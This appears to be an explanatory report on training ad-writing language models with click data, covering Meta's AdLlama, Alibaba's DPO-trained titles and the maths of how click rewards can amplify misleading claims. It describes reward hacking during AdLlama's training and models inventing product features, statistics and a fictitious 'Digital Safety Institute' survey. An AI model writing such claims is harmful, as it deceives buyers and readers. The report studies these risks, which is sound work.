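# Deception in persuasive text optimized for clicks and engagement

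## Persuasive text, engagement metrics and the problem of deception

A text generator is a language model that writes persuasive text, such as advertisements, headlines, social media posts and sales pitches. A company can improve one by showing its output to an audience, counting clicks and other responses, and training the model to write more text like the text that did well. Advertising platforms now build text generators into the service they sell. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began rolling out new text generation and testing tools for advertisers in June 2026. According to *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026), advertisers need only supply context and guidance, and Meta's system does the rest. A count of clicks doesn't measure whether the text was true,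 so this kind of training may reward misleading claims along with good writing.

In this example, a text generator writes three ads for a 20-litre backpack. The backpack costs $45, has a padded laptop sleeve and is not waterproof. The advertiser shows each ad 10,000 times. The counts are invented.

| Ad | Clicks | Clicks per showing | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A 20-litre backpack with a padded laptop sleeve, $45." | 200 | 2.0% | 16 |
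| "The only backpack you will ever love." | 220 | 2.2% | 15 |
| "Fully waterproof, so your laptop stays dry in any storm." | 310 | 3.1% | 28 |

On these numbers, a system trained only on clicks would learn to write ads like the third one, but only experiments can show whether invented features really draw more clicks. US law would forbid only the third ad. In its policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), which polices advertising, calls an ad deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC explains in its guide for advertisers that a product's features matter in this sense. The first ad is accurate, and the second makes no claim that anyone could check.

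### Language models and training on feedback

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers give it a body of writing and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. That writing often amounts to hundreds of billions of words or more, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). To write, the model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Some of the writing it learned from was meant to persuade, so a model can produce passable ad copy before anyone has trained it to sell.

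Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the model on feedback, comes later. The model writes something, the text receives a score, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to write what scored well. The score might be a person's rating, a count of clicks, or the output of a reward model, a second model trained on past results to predict how a new text will perform. Jones and Bergen point out that RL could lead a model to persuasion methods its developers would not have found or even understood, and that click-through rates could quickly supply large amounts of feedback. Meta has since trained AdLlama, a model that writes ads, on click data.

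Advertisers used clicks to choose between ads long before this. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows people one of two versions of an ad and keeps the one that does better. The test changes which ad runs but not how the writer produces ads. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an intermediate case, in which a team tested generated search ads, noticed that the successful ones contained a call to action and the user's search term, and built both into the steps the model follows. A person still decided which lessons from the clicks to pass on to the model and could have rejected one such as "say it is waterproof", whereas RL can train the model on clicks without that person's involvement.

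### What a click stands in for

An engagement metric measures what an audience does with a text. The click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the text was shown. The conversion rate is the share of views or clicks that end in a purchase, a sign-up or some other action the advertiser wants. Likes and shares are the equivalent metrics for posts and headlines.

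All of these are proxies, measured quantities that stand in for what one wants. The backpack company presumably wants profitable sales to people who keep the bag and come back. It counts clicks because they arrive within minutes and cost nothing to record. Purchases are a closer measure of the goal, but the honest ad in the example would still lose, because 9% of those who clicked on the waterproof claim bought the bag, compared with 8% for the accurate description. Buyers will discover that the bag isn't waterproof only when it rains. The FTC notes that sellers ordinarily have little incentive to misrepresent a cheap product that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves. This applies less to backpacks, since most people who buy one do not need another for years.

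Researchers who study advertising in chatbots have begun to measure the proxy and the goal separately. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark built on human judgments, people compare two versions of a chatbot answer that contains an ad. They say which ad they would be more likely to click if they had to click on one, which version feels more trustworthy and less manipulative, and which they prefer overall. Separate questions are useful because the answers may differ. Since saying one would click is easier than clicking, the answer to the first question is only a proxy for actual clicks, which are themselves a proxy for the goal.

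Clicks are also noisy. In the first round of the search-ad test, *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* compared generic copy with copy generated for each of 3,000 search terms. CTR rose by 1.21 percentage points on phones and 0.38 on desktops, but neither gain was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.055 and 0.269). A real difference between two ads can be hard to tell from chance, and a model trained on a small sample of clicks will partly learn random variation.

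### Persuasion, puffery, error and deception

Complaints about machine-written advertising often fail to distinguish these four things. Persuasion is the broadest. Jones and Bergen define it as influencing people by appealing to their thinking or decision-making in a way they could in principle resist. The first backpack ad does this with facts, which they call rational persuasion. Manipulation instead works covertly through weaknesses in how people decide, and deception is manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs. A deceptive ad is therefore also a persuasive ad, so evidence that a text generator persuades well does not by itself show how it persuades. The boundary is not always sharp, and an ad that mentions only the true facts in its favour falls near it.

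Puffery is vague praise or obvious exaggeration that the law assumes no reasonable consumer relies on, such as "The only backpack you will ever love." According to an earlier decision that the FTC quotes in its statement, sellers have some latitude to use puffery but may not credit a product with benefits it lacks. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and would lead buyers to more readily believe the suggestion that this antenna was better than others. Because context matters, a list of harmless phrases would be a poor way to identify puffery.

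An error is an unintended falsehood. A text generator might call a backpack "waterproof" simply because many backpack ads in its training data use the word. If the product facts it received did not mention water, the claim is a fabrication, a claim with no basis in what the model was given. If the facts stated that the bag leaks, the claim is a misrepresentation, which contradicts or distorts the facts provided. Both terms describe how the text relates to those facts, regardless of why the model wrote it.

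A text can deceive without containing a false sentence. Suppose a backpack has leaky seams but uses the same fabric as a waterproof sailing jacket. An ad that mentions only the fabric is true, but many readers will conclude that the bag keeps water out. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement made to imply a falsehood, and they count it as deception when the listener comes to believe the falsehood.

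Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects one on C. S. Lewis. She has caused a false belief, which counts as deceiving under the dictionary definition and for some philosophers. Many others hold that deceiving must be intentional and use "mislead" for the wider category that includes unintended cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats the intentional account as the standard view. Another case fits language models fairly well. Someone who has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe, but convinces a traveller that it is, arguably deceives the traveller if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. On that view, deception still requires intent, but the deceiver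 need not believe the claim is false.

AI researchers have split along similar lines. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology and requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention. It counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change what the receiver does, to the sender's benefit. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how judging by output alone can go wrong. A machine might flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the result would look like a cover-up, even though nothing in the machine selected that result for its effect on anyone.

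A middle position defines intent by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes from Ward and colleagues the account that an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one action over another. In the backpack example, suppose readers were going to believe the bag was waterproof whatever the ad said. If the accurate ad would then serve the system just as well as the false one, the system chose the false ad to produce that belief, and so intended it. The test excludes accidents without requiring anyone to settle whether a language model has a mind.

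The FTC's test for deception depends on whether an ad is likely to mislead and does not require intent. This seems the right starting point for advertising, since a misleading claim can harm a buyer even if it was accidental. But the test does not distinguish random errors from learned habits, which need different remedies. Comparing a model's claims before and after it trains on clicks can help distinguish them. If misleading claims become more common with everything else held fixed, the training caused the increase. That result would be close to what Jones and Bergen call strategic deception, in which the tendency to deceive depends on rewards or instructions. It would not show that the model developed the aim of deceiving on its own, a stronger claim that Shkolnikov rightly treats separately.

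### Generated ads against human ones

Misleading ads matter more if people respond to them, so it helps to know how generated ads compare with ads made by people. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, December 2025) reports two experiments with ads for a phone called Xphone.

The first study tested four one-line ads on 400 people in the United States. Two were human-written ads from earlier research, and GPT-3.5, already an old model, wrote the other two. Each pair had one ad aimed at people high in openness (a taste for new ideas) and one at people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Participants rated a single ad, then saw all four and picked a favourite. The generated ads received 51.1% of the picks and the human ones 48.9%. These figures include people whose personality did not match the ad they chose. Among matched participants, there was no significant difference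 in how people rated the two sources. The picks also varied by trait, with the human ad doing better for openness (31.8% against 26.2%) and the generated ad doing better for neuroticism (24.9% against 17.0%).

AI-made ads won more clearly in the second experiment, which added pictures. Each of 800 people chose between a human-made ad and an AI-made one, and 59.1% preferred the AI version. The researchers built the ads on four principles of persuasion and assigned 200 people to each. People chose the AI ad 63.0% of the time for appeals to authority, 62.5% for appeals to popularity and 59.5% for appeals to reason. For scarcity ("limited time only"), the figure was 51.5%, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

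I would not read 59.1% as a measure of how much better language models write.

The images came from Midjourney, an image generator, so the comparison covers pictures as well as words. Participants saw only one pair of ads for each principle, so the result rests on four pairs, however many people judged them. One of the researchers also picked the AI text by hand from the output of three models. Choosing the most appealing of several candidates favours the AI side unless the human ads went through the same selection, though Meguellati and colleagues call the choice conservative because a professional would have picked better. The study measured forced choices about one phone in an online survey, not real clicks or purchases.

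Their finding that AI ads stay ahead even when people recognize them also needs to be read with care. Among participants who correctly identified the AI ad, 235 preferred it and 232 preferred the human one, almost an even split. The claimed lead comes from comparing the AI ad's 50.3% share in that group with the 40.9% that human ads received in the whole sample.

Neither experiment measured accuracy. The prompts for the first gave GPT-3.5 the phone's name and the kind of person to target, but no facts about the phone. In the second, the AI ads did best with appeals to authority and popularity. These appeals typically rest on factual claims that experts endorse a product or that many people use it. An advertiser of a real phone would need evidence for such claims, and a text generator without that evidence could easily invent them.

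So generated ads can compete with human ones, at least in surveys, and methods for training the generators on the ads' results already exist. Does optimizing a text generator for engagement increase deception? How should one define deception and measure it across thousands of texts that lawyers won't review? Which changes to training, checks before publication or liability rules for the companies involved can limit it?

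## How click data trains an ad writer

Meta's AdLlama writes ads for Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta trained it on clicks and reports a test on nearly 35,000 advertisers. Microsoft had built a related system by 2021. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes how reinforcement learning was used to make pretrained language models write more attractive ads. Training against a learned model of the environment reduced the data needed, and Microsoft put the system into production in its search engine, Bing.

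AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a feature of the tool advertisers use to build Facebook campaigns. An advertiser types an ad, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five texts to run. The advertiser can also edit the suggestions or ignore them.

Meta trained the first two versions of the feature's model to imitate example rewrites of ads, without using click data. For the first version, released in November 2023, it trained a small Llama 2 language model on ads paired with their rewrites. A larger Llama model had written the rewrites under instructions such as "make actionable" and "focus selling point". For the second version, Meta added rewrites by human contractors. Jiang and colleagues note that the machine-written examples were more creative but had "higher hallucination rates", meaning that they more often contained invented material.

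### Pairs of ads that differ only in their text

Before Text Generation existed, advertisers could already write several texts for one ad, and Meta's system would test them and look for the one that drew the most engagement. The picture, title and targeting stayed the same. The click data came from these tests. The AdLlama team took English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and matched texts from the same ad into about 7 million pairs. In each pair, they labelled the text with the higher CTR as preferred.

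If the accurate backpack ad and the one calling the bag waterproof made such a pair, the waterproof ad would be the preferred text. The label doesn't record whether the bag is waterproof. It also doesn't record the size of the gap, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within a pair directly to the text, which is a little too strong. A text with a 3% CTR gets only about 60 clicks in 2,000 showings, so chance alone typically separates the CTRs of two equally good texts by about half a percentage point. Meta's system was also searching for the most engaging text while it collected the data, so the two texts in a pair may not have reached the same kinds of people.

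### A score for new texts

The pairs rank only texts that advertisers have already run, whereas training needs a score for whatever the model writes next. A reward model supplies it. Given a prompt x and an ad text y, it produces a number r(x, y), and the developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into scores. If the two texts in a pair have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first has the higher CTR is

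P(first beats second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give each text a 50% chance of winning. If the first text scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, its chance is 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores so that the formula gives high probabilities to the texts that actually won. For each pair, they compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the winner. The loss is 0.13 when the winner scored two points higher and 2.13 when it scored two points lower, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

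The team also tried training a reward model to predict each text's click-through rate. This model was worse at predicting which of two similar texts would do better, and that matters more for training an ad writer than predicting the exact rate.

Even the pairwise version picked the winner in only about 57% of pairs it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of its errors must come from noise in the labels, which no model could predict. Such a weak score can still steer training, because random errors tend to cancel out over many texts, while any consistent tendency in what people click adds up.

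### What the training maximizes

With the reward model fixed, RL adjusts the ad writer to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts and over the texts it writes in response:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀) − α · length(y)

Here π is the ad writer in training, which assigns a probability to every possible text given a prompt. The prompts come from a set of about 5.5 million human-written ad texts. The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the text.

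The second term penalizes drift from π₀, the model at the start of training, which here is the second imitation model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. To compute it, one takes a text that the new model writes, divides its probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, takes the natural logarithm, and averages over many such texts. The result is 0 if the two models behave identically. If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to write each text it produces, the result is about 2.3. The penalty keeps the writer close to ordinary ad language, where the reward model's scores are more likely to be meaningful. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

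The last term multiplies the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text by α. The developers added it because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

The ad writer that exactly maximizes this objective is the starting model with each text's probability multiplied by exp((r(x, y) − α · length(y)) / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes the accurate backpack ad 20 times as often as an equally long ad that calls the backpack waterproof, and the reward model scores the waterproof ad half a point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds shift by a factor of 2.7, and the accurate ad remains about seven times as common. With β at 0.1, they shift by a factor of 148, and the waterproof ad becomes about seven times as common. These values are invented, since Jiang and colleagues don't publish theirs. The drift penalty can therefore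 preserve the starting model's accuracy only if β is large enough, and it cannot add any. AdLlama's starting model had learned partly from the rewrites with the higher hallucination rates.

The developers approached this optimum with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Scores rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. This is reward hacking, in which the model scores higher by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better text. The team therefore went back to a version saved earlier in training, which they chose with a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human preference ratings.

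Such checks are well suited to catching nonsense. A fluent false claim that attracts clicks is harder to catch, because both reward models learned from clicks and would score it highly. The human raters could have noticed that the claim was false only if they knew the facts about the product.

### The field test

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta ran an A/B test on 34,849 advertisers in the United States, randomly assigning AdLlama to 17,217 of them and the second imitation model to the other 17,632. Both groups had an AI writing tool, so the test measured the effect of training on clicks. It did not compare generated ads with human-written ones.

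Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher CTR (p = 0.0296), a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 6.7% comes from a regression that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier CTR and other characteristics. Without those adjustments, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative gap of 13%.

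The analysis covered the ads each advertiser created during the ten weeks to prompt a direct response, such as a click or a purchase, and counted their results in Facebook's mobile feed. It included ads for which the advertiser ignored AdLlama's suggestions, so the effect on ads that used its wording may be larger than 6.7%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers were more willing to use AdLlama's suggestions. Some of the gain in clicks may come from having more texts rather than better ones, because Meta's delivery system favours the texts that perform best and had more to choose from.

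Jiang and colleagues counted clicks, showings, ads and variations, but not purchases. They describe CTR as a proxy for the conversion rate, which they considered the true goal but too noisy to train on because purchases are rare. Neither the paper nor its supplement contains any measure of accuracy or of misleading claims. The researchers didn't check the generated texts against product facts, ask readers what they had come to believe, or count complaints. Their list of limitations mentions creativity, tone and the diversity of ads on the platform, but not truth. Their only comment on invented content is about the imitation models' training data, and it includes no figure. The experiment is good evidence that click training raises clicks, but it doesn't show how misleading AdLlama's ads were compared with the imitation model's.

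One safeguard was that advertisers had to select a generated text before it could run, and a backpack company presumably knows whether its bag is waterproof. How well this works depends on how carefully advertisers read the suggestions and whether they object to a flattering mistake, and the test has no data on either. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward model could weight a text's CTR by the likelihood that advertisers would select it. That would bring the advertiser's judgment into training, but it would reward text that advertisers approve of even when it is untrue.

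### Learning to beat the human-written text

AdLlama's reward model learned from clicks on ads written by people. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes training with clicks on generated ads. The researchers generated product titles for display ads on a large shopping platform. A generated title counted as a success if its CTR was higher than that of the human-written title for the same product.

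When the team first asked a language model for many titles per product, it produced near-duplicates, and most did worse than the human-written title. So they built a collection of strong ad texts, some written by experts and some that had already earned high click-through rates, each with notes on how to imitate its style. For every new product, the system retrieves the five most relevant examples and writes one title in the style of each. The team generated a million titles for 200,000 products this way and ran them alongside the human-written ones for two weeks, on 5% of the platform's traffic.

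About half of the titles beat the one the merchant had written. Each winner became the preferred text in a training pair, and the merchant's title became the rejected one, for a total of 500,000 pairs. If merchants tend to stuff their titles with keywords, as Chen and colleagues observe, the model learns to avoid that. It would also learn to avoid any caution merchants show about what they promise.

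Many of these products had few views, and an earlier attempt with unweighted pairs had produced titles that won only 42.1% of the time. The researchers therefore gave each pair a weight with two parts. The first part reflects the size of the win. If three titles beat the human text for one product by 0.2, 0.5 and 1 percentage point, they receive values of 0.5, 1.25 and 2.5. The second part reflects reliability. The researchers ran the same titles on a second, identically arranged share of the traffic, and halved the weight if the winner did not win again.

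Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula above for the ideal ad writer, without the length penalty, to express a text's score as β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)). This score measures how much more likely the model has become to write that text since training began. Putting the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for training the ad writer directly. Reducing this loss makes the winning title more probable relative to the losing one. Chen and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by the pair's weight.

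They then compared five methods on a million new products, again over two weeks and against the human-written titles.

| Method | Products where the generated title won | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no extra training | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the most relevant example | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Imitating the best winner for each product | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO with unweighted pairs | 56.0% | +3.48% |
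| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.76% |

All three methods that learned from the test's clicks beat the human titles, while the two that did not learn from them lost. This comparison is more demanding than AdLlama's because the baseline is the text the merchant would otherwise have used. When the platform adopted the system across all its traffic in late 2024, the gain was smaller, at 1.11% in CTR and 1.02% in revenue per thousand showings.

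Chen and colleagues addressed fabrication only in the prompt, where they told the model not to invent details such as prices, promotions or endorsements. The reward does not enforce this rule, and they never measured whether the titles followed it. In one of their success stories, the merchant's title for an electric toothbrush mentioned soft bristles and a gift set for couples, while the trained model's title begins with "[IPX7 Waterproof]", a water-resistance rating. The toothbrush may well have that rating, but the paper shows the titles without the product information behind them, so a reader cannot tell whether the model chose a real feature or invented one. Another title, for a heated knee massager, opens with "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!", which sounds like a satisfied customer although a model wrote it.

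### Who approves generated ads in 2026

Meta's text generator still formally requires the advertiser's approval. According to *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a Meta guide for software that creates ads automatically, the advertiser first opts in. Meta then adds its suggestions to a paused ad, which runs only after the advertiser has reviewed and activated it. Meta does not guarantee that the suggestions are accurate. In the guide's example, the advertiser offers "some cool LED TV at cheap price". One suggestion calls this an "unbeatable price" and tells people to "save big", and another describes the televisions as "high-quality", which the advertiser had not claimed. An advertiser who objects to any suggestion has to create a new ad without the feature.

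Other automatic changes get less scrutiny. Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, updated in February 2026, applies the same pause to features that Meta labels as generated with AI. It doesn't give ad text translation that label or list it among the features that advertisers can preview, so software that follows the guide could publish a translated ad that nobody at the company has read.

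Some advertisers say that Meta has changed their ads without being asked. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, relays complaints first reported by the trade magazine Adweek. The bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody there had made, after an account update switched on an AI feature. Exverus, an advertising agency, said that Meta's tools had translated copy and added links and images, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled them. These complaints from a few unhappy customers show that unrequested changes happen, but not how often. Meta also planned new terms that would make advertisers "solely responsible" for such changes (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*), but it had paused them by November 10 (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And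 Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*).

Google can start running generated ad text before the advertiser reviews it. *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns* describes how Google writes headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's web page for campaigns that run across its services. Google refreshes the text at least every 48 hours and recommends leaving the feature on. A generated line runs only if Google predicts that it will perform better than the advertiser's own, which is close to the Alibaba team's definition of success. Google says that drawing on the web page keeps the ads accurate, but if the page is wrong or out of date, the ad can repeat the error.

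Ads in search results work in a similar way. The generated text draws on the advertiser's website, existing ads and keywords, according to Google's *About text customisation in search campaigns*. Since September 2026, Google has automatically moved campaigns that use the feature to AI Max, its wider package of AI tools for search ads. Google tells advertisers to use a report to monitor the text for accuracy, and they can remove any line. New lines arrive every few days, so an advertiser who checks the report once a month will find some mistakes only after customers have seen them.

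Amazon gives advertisers the smallest role in writing the ads. Its sponsored prompts invite shoppers to ask about a product, and a click opens a conversation with Amazon's shopping assistant. Amazon turned the prompts on automatically for existing US campaigns of two common types, though advertisers can pause them. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Amazon's system generates the prompts from product data, and advertisers do not write or configure them. Since March 25, 2026, advertisers have paid when shoppers click on the prompts. Amazon reports that adding prompts to one of these ad types raises conversions by 6%, but it gives no figure for how often the generated text is correct.

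None of these company pages explains whether clicks on the new ads go back into training the models that write them, though Meta comes closest. Hutchinson quotes Meta describing the ad tool it launched in June 2026 as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next", and PPC Land reports that Meta's text suggestions now draw on past ad performance. Meta could do this without changing the model, by showing it an advertiser's most successful ads before it writes, or it could retrain the model on the new clicks. Jiang and colleagues propose retraining as a way to improve AdLlama, which had learned from a single batch of past ads. They write that a model that kept learning from its own results could generate kinds of ad text that no advertiser had used before and learn which ones people click.

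## Why a click reward can favour misleading claims

A model trained on clicks learns from a decision people make before they can check the claims. Someone who sees the ad for the "fully waterproof" backpack can judge it only by the ad, and clicks because a waterproof bag sounds useful. The first heavy rain may come weeks later, after the click has entered the training data as a success. Training on purchases would help with claims that shoppers can check before paying, such as the price, but not with claims they can test only by using the product. Someone who buys a supplement that supposedly protects the heart may never find out whether it does.

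The reward model cannot correct for this, because it predicts clicks from text. If two companies run the same ad for a waterproof bag and one of the bags leaks, both ads get the same score. Adding the product facts to the model's input would change little, because developers would still train it on clicks from people who did not have those facts. Unless those people already knew the product, the model would not learn from their clicks to score the true ad higher.

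Allowing false claims also gives a writer more options. A truthful ad for the backpack can mention only what is real, such as the laptop sleeve and the price. A writer who is free to invent can use all of that, plus any feature readers might want. The best-scoring text from this larger set of options must score at least as high as the best-scoring true one, and it usually scores higher unless the product already has everything readers want. Most false claims may still be clumsy or unbelievable, but optimization favours the ones that get clicks.

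A click reward doesn't count the losses that a misleading claim causes. The buyer has spent $45 on a bag that leaks. A rival that pays for sealed seams can only make the same claim as the company that didn't, and loses sales to it. The platform may even profit from misleading ads. According to the OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, internal documents show that scam and illegal ads brought in up to 10% of Meta's annual revenue, and that its systems blocked an ad only when they calculated a 95% certainty of fraud. These figures are evidence about the platform's incentives and don't show how text generators behave.

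### How 1% can become 60%

A small advantage in the reward can have a large effect on what a model writes. Without the length penalty, the formula for the ideal ad writer multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling. Suppose that a share p of the starting model's texts are misleading, and that each of them scores d points higher than each honest text. After training, the misleading share is

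p · exp(d/β) / (p · exp(d/β) + 1 − p)

If p is 1%, d is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then exp(d/β) is exp(5), or about 148, and the new share is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or 60%. This takes only a modest advantage, since in the Bradley-Terry model a d of 0.5 means that a misleading text beats an honest one in 62% of comparisons.

| Change to the example | Misleading share after training |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
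| Stronger drift penalty, β = 0.2 | 11% |
| Much stronger drift penalty, β = 0.5 | 2.7% |
| Smaller advantage, d = 0.1 | 2.7% |
| Larger advantage, d = 1 | 99.6% |
| Rarer at the start, p = 0.1% | 13% |
| Honest texts score higher, d = −0.5 | under 0.01% |

The result depends only on the ratio of d to β, so a published β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward. The last row shows that the same training almost eliminates misleading texts if honest ones score higher.

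The example assumes that all misleading texts have the same advantage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs, but the theorem covers any unwanted property that a text either has or lacks. Training makes the property more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among texts that have it than among texts that lack it. This average depends heavily on the top scores. Suppose nine in ten misleading texts score 0.2 points below the honest ones, and the tenth scores one point above. Misleading texts then score worse on average, but with β at 0.1, training raises their share from 1% to 96%. Honest texts with exceptionally high scores would have an equally strong effect in the opposite direction.

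The effect of training also depends on how the 1% is spread across products. The calculation applies to each prompt separately, and the example assumes that the model misleads 1% of the time on every prompt. If it misleads half the time on 2% of products and never on the rest, the overall rate is still 1%, but training raises it only to about 2%, because the formula multiplies probabilities and cannot raise a probability of zero. In practice, a language model gives some probability to almost any fluent claim, though that probability may be tiny.

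Two further assumptions are that training reaches the ideal writer and that no part of the reward depends on accuracy. Developers often stop training before that point, as AdLlama's did, which would normally make the shift smaller. A penalty of more than half a point on every misleading text would reverse the shift in the example, if there were a way to recognize those texts.

A company can also leave the model unchanged, generate several candidates and run the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this also favours properties associated with high scores, though the effect is weaker when there are few candidates. If 1% of candidates are misleading and a misleading one always scores highest, choosing the best of ten produces a misleading text 9.6% of the time. With a hundred candidates, the figure is 63%.

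### Whether misleading text earns more clicks

Everything so far depends on the sign of d, and the evidence on that is mixed. Some of the best evidence comes from social media. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* compares posts by the same user, which removes differences in popularity between users. On all seven platforms it covers, a user's posts received more engagement when they linked to lower-quality news sources. But a poor source can publish a true story, and the stories may have differed in topic as well as in quality.

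Clickbait, the use of teasing or sensational headlines to attract clicks, does not always work, and some older experiments had already cast doubt on it. In the first one described in Penn State's *Clickbait headlines might not lure readers much, may confuse AI*, researchers randomly assigned 150 people to one of eight types of headline and measured whether they would read or share the story. *Emotion Sells*, by Shin, DeFelice and Kim, separates "information bait", which arouses curiosity, from "rage bait", which provokes anger. An infuriating headline can still be accurate. According to Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point*, posts with information bait drew fewer likes, shares and comments, while rage bait remained effective at raising engagement.

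Text that language models write to be engaging seems to differ from text that engages real readers. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares real answers from an online platform with answers that models wrote for the same four levels of engagement. When asked for more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among the real answers, higher engagement was associated with more emotional expression and, weakly, with less explicit reasoning. A model merely told to be engaging may therefore invent evidence that doesn't increase engagement. Training on real clicks could make such invention less common but encourage emotional exaggeration.

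*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested the effect of invented evidence on people's opinions. Each of the 33 participants debated GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, four times and read two fixed arguments, for 198 trials in all. The topics, such as limits on space tourism, were ones on which few people have firm views. Participants rated their agreement from one to seven before and after, and the researchers counted how often opinion moved in the intended direction.

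| What the participant met | Opinion moved as intended |
|---|---|
| Fixed argument by a person | 32.1% |
| Fixed argument by the model | 45.9% |
| Plain debate | 42.7% |
| Debate with personalization | 34.0% |
| Debate with statistics, invented if necessary | 43.5% |
| Debate with personalization and invented statistics | 51.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Timm and colleagues emphasize the combined strategy's 51% against 32% for human arguments, but even those two intervals overlap widely. Invented statistics alone did no better than plain debate. The researchers suggest that this weak result came from statistics poorly suited to the opponent. In one exchange, for example, the model cited what climate reporting costs companies to an opponent who favoured regulating them.

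The combined strategy tailored its arguments more closely to each participant. One copy of the model analysed the participant's job, education and personality, another generated statistics to suit, and a third wrote the reply. In a debate about content moderation, the statistics agent cited a "Digital Safety Institute" survey in which 62% of social media users believed that moderation leads to healthier discourse. The combination may have worked because of the invented numbers, the personal details, the extra planning or chance. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot separate the effect of false statistics from that of genuine ones, because no group received only genuine ones. The study also measured opinions after a debate rather than clicks on an ad.

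*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which the factors that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. This could happen even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, for example if a model that makes more claims is more persuasive but also makes more mistakes.

### What happens when headline writers train on clicks

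Training can favour misleading text if the reward model scores it higher, even if it does not attract more real clicks. Reward models for headlines can be poor predictors of clicks. *LOLA* used 17,681 headline tests from Upworthy, a news publisher, and found that even a language model trained for the task picked the catchiest headline only marginally more often than chance.

Individual tests are also noisy. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) describes two Upworthy headlines for the same article that had click-through rates of 0.63% and 0.87%, and attributes the 38% difference to framing. But the headlines got only 19 and 26 clicks from about 3,000 showings each, so chance could easily explain the gap. A pattern can still emerge across thousands of tests, and training can then exaggerate it.

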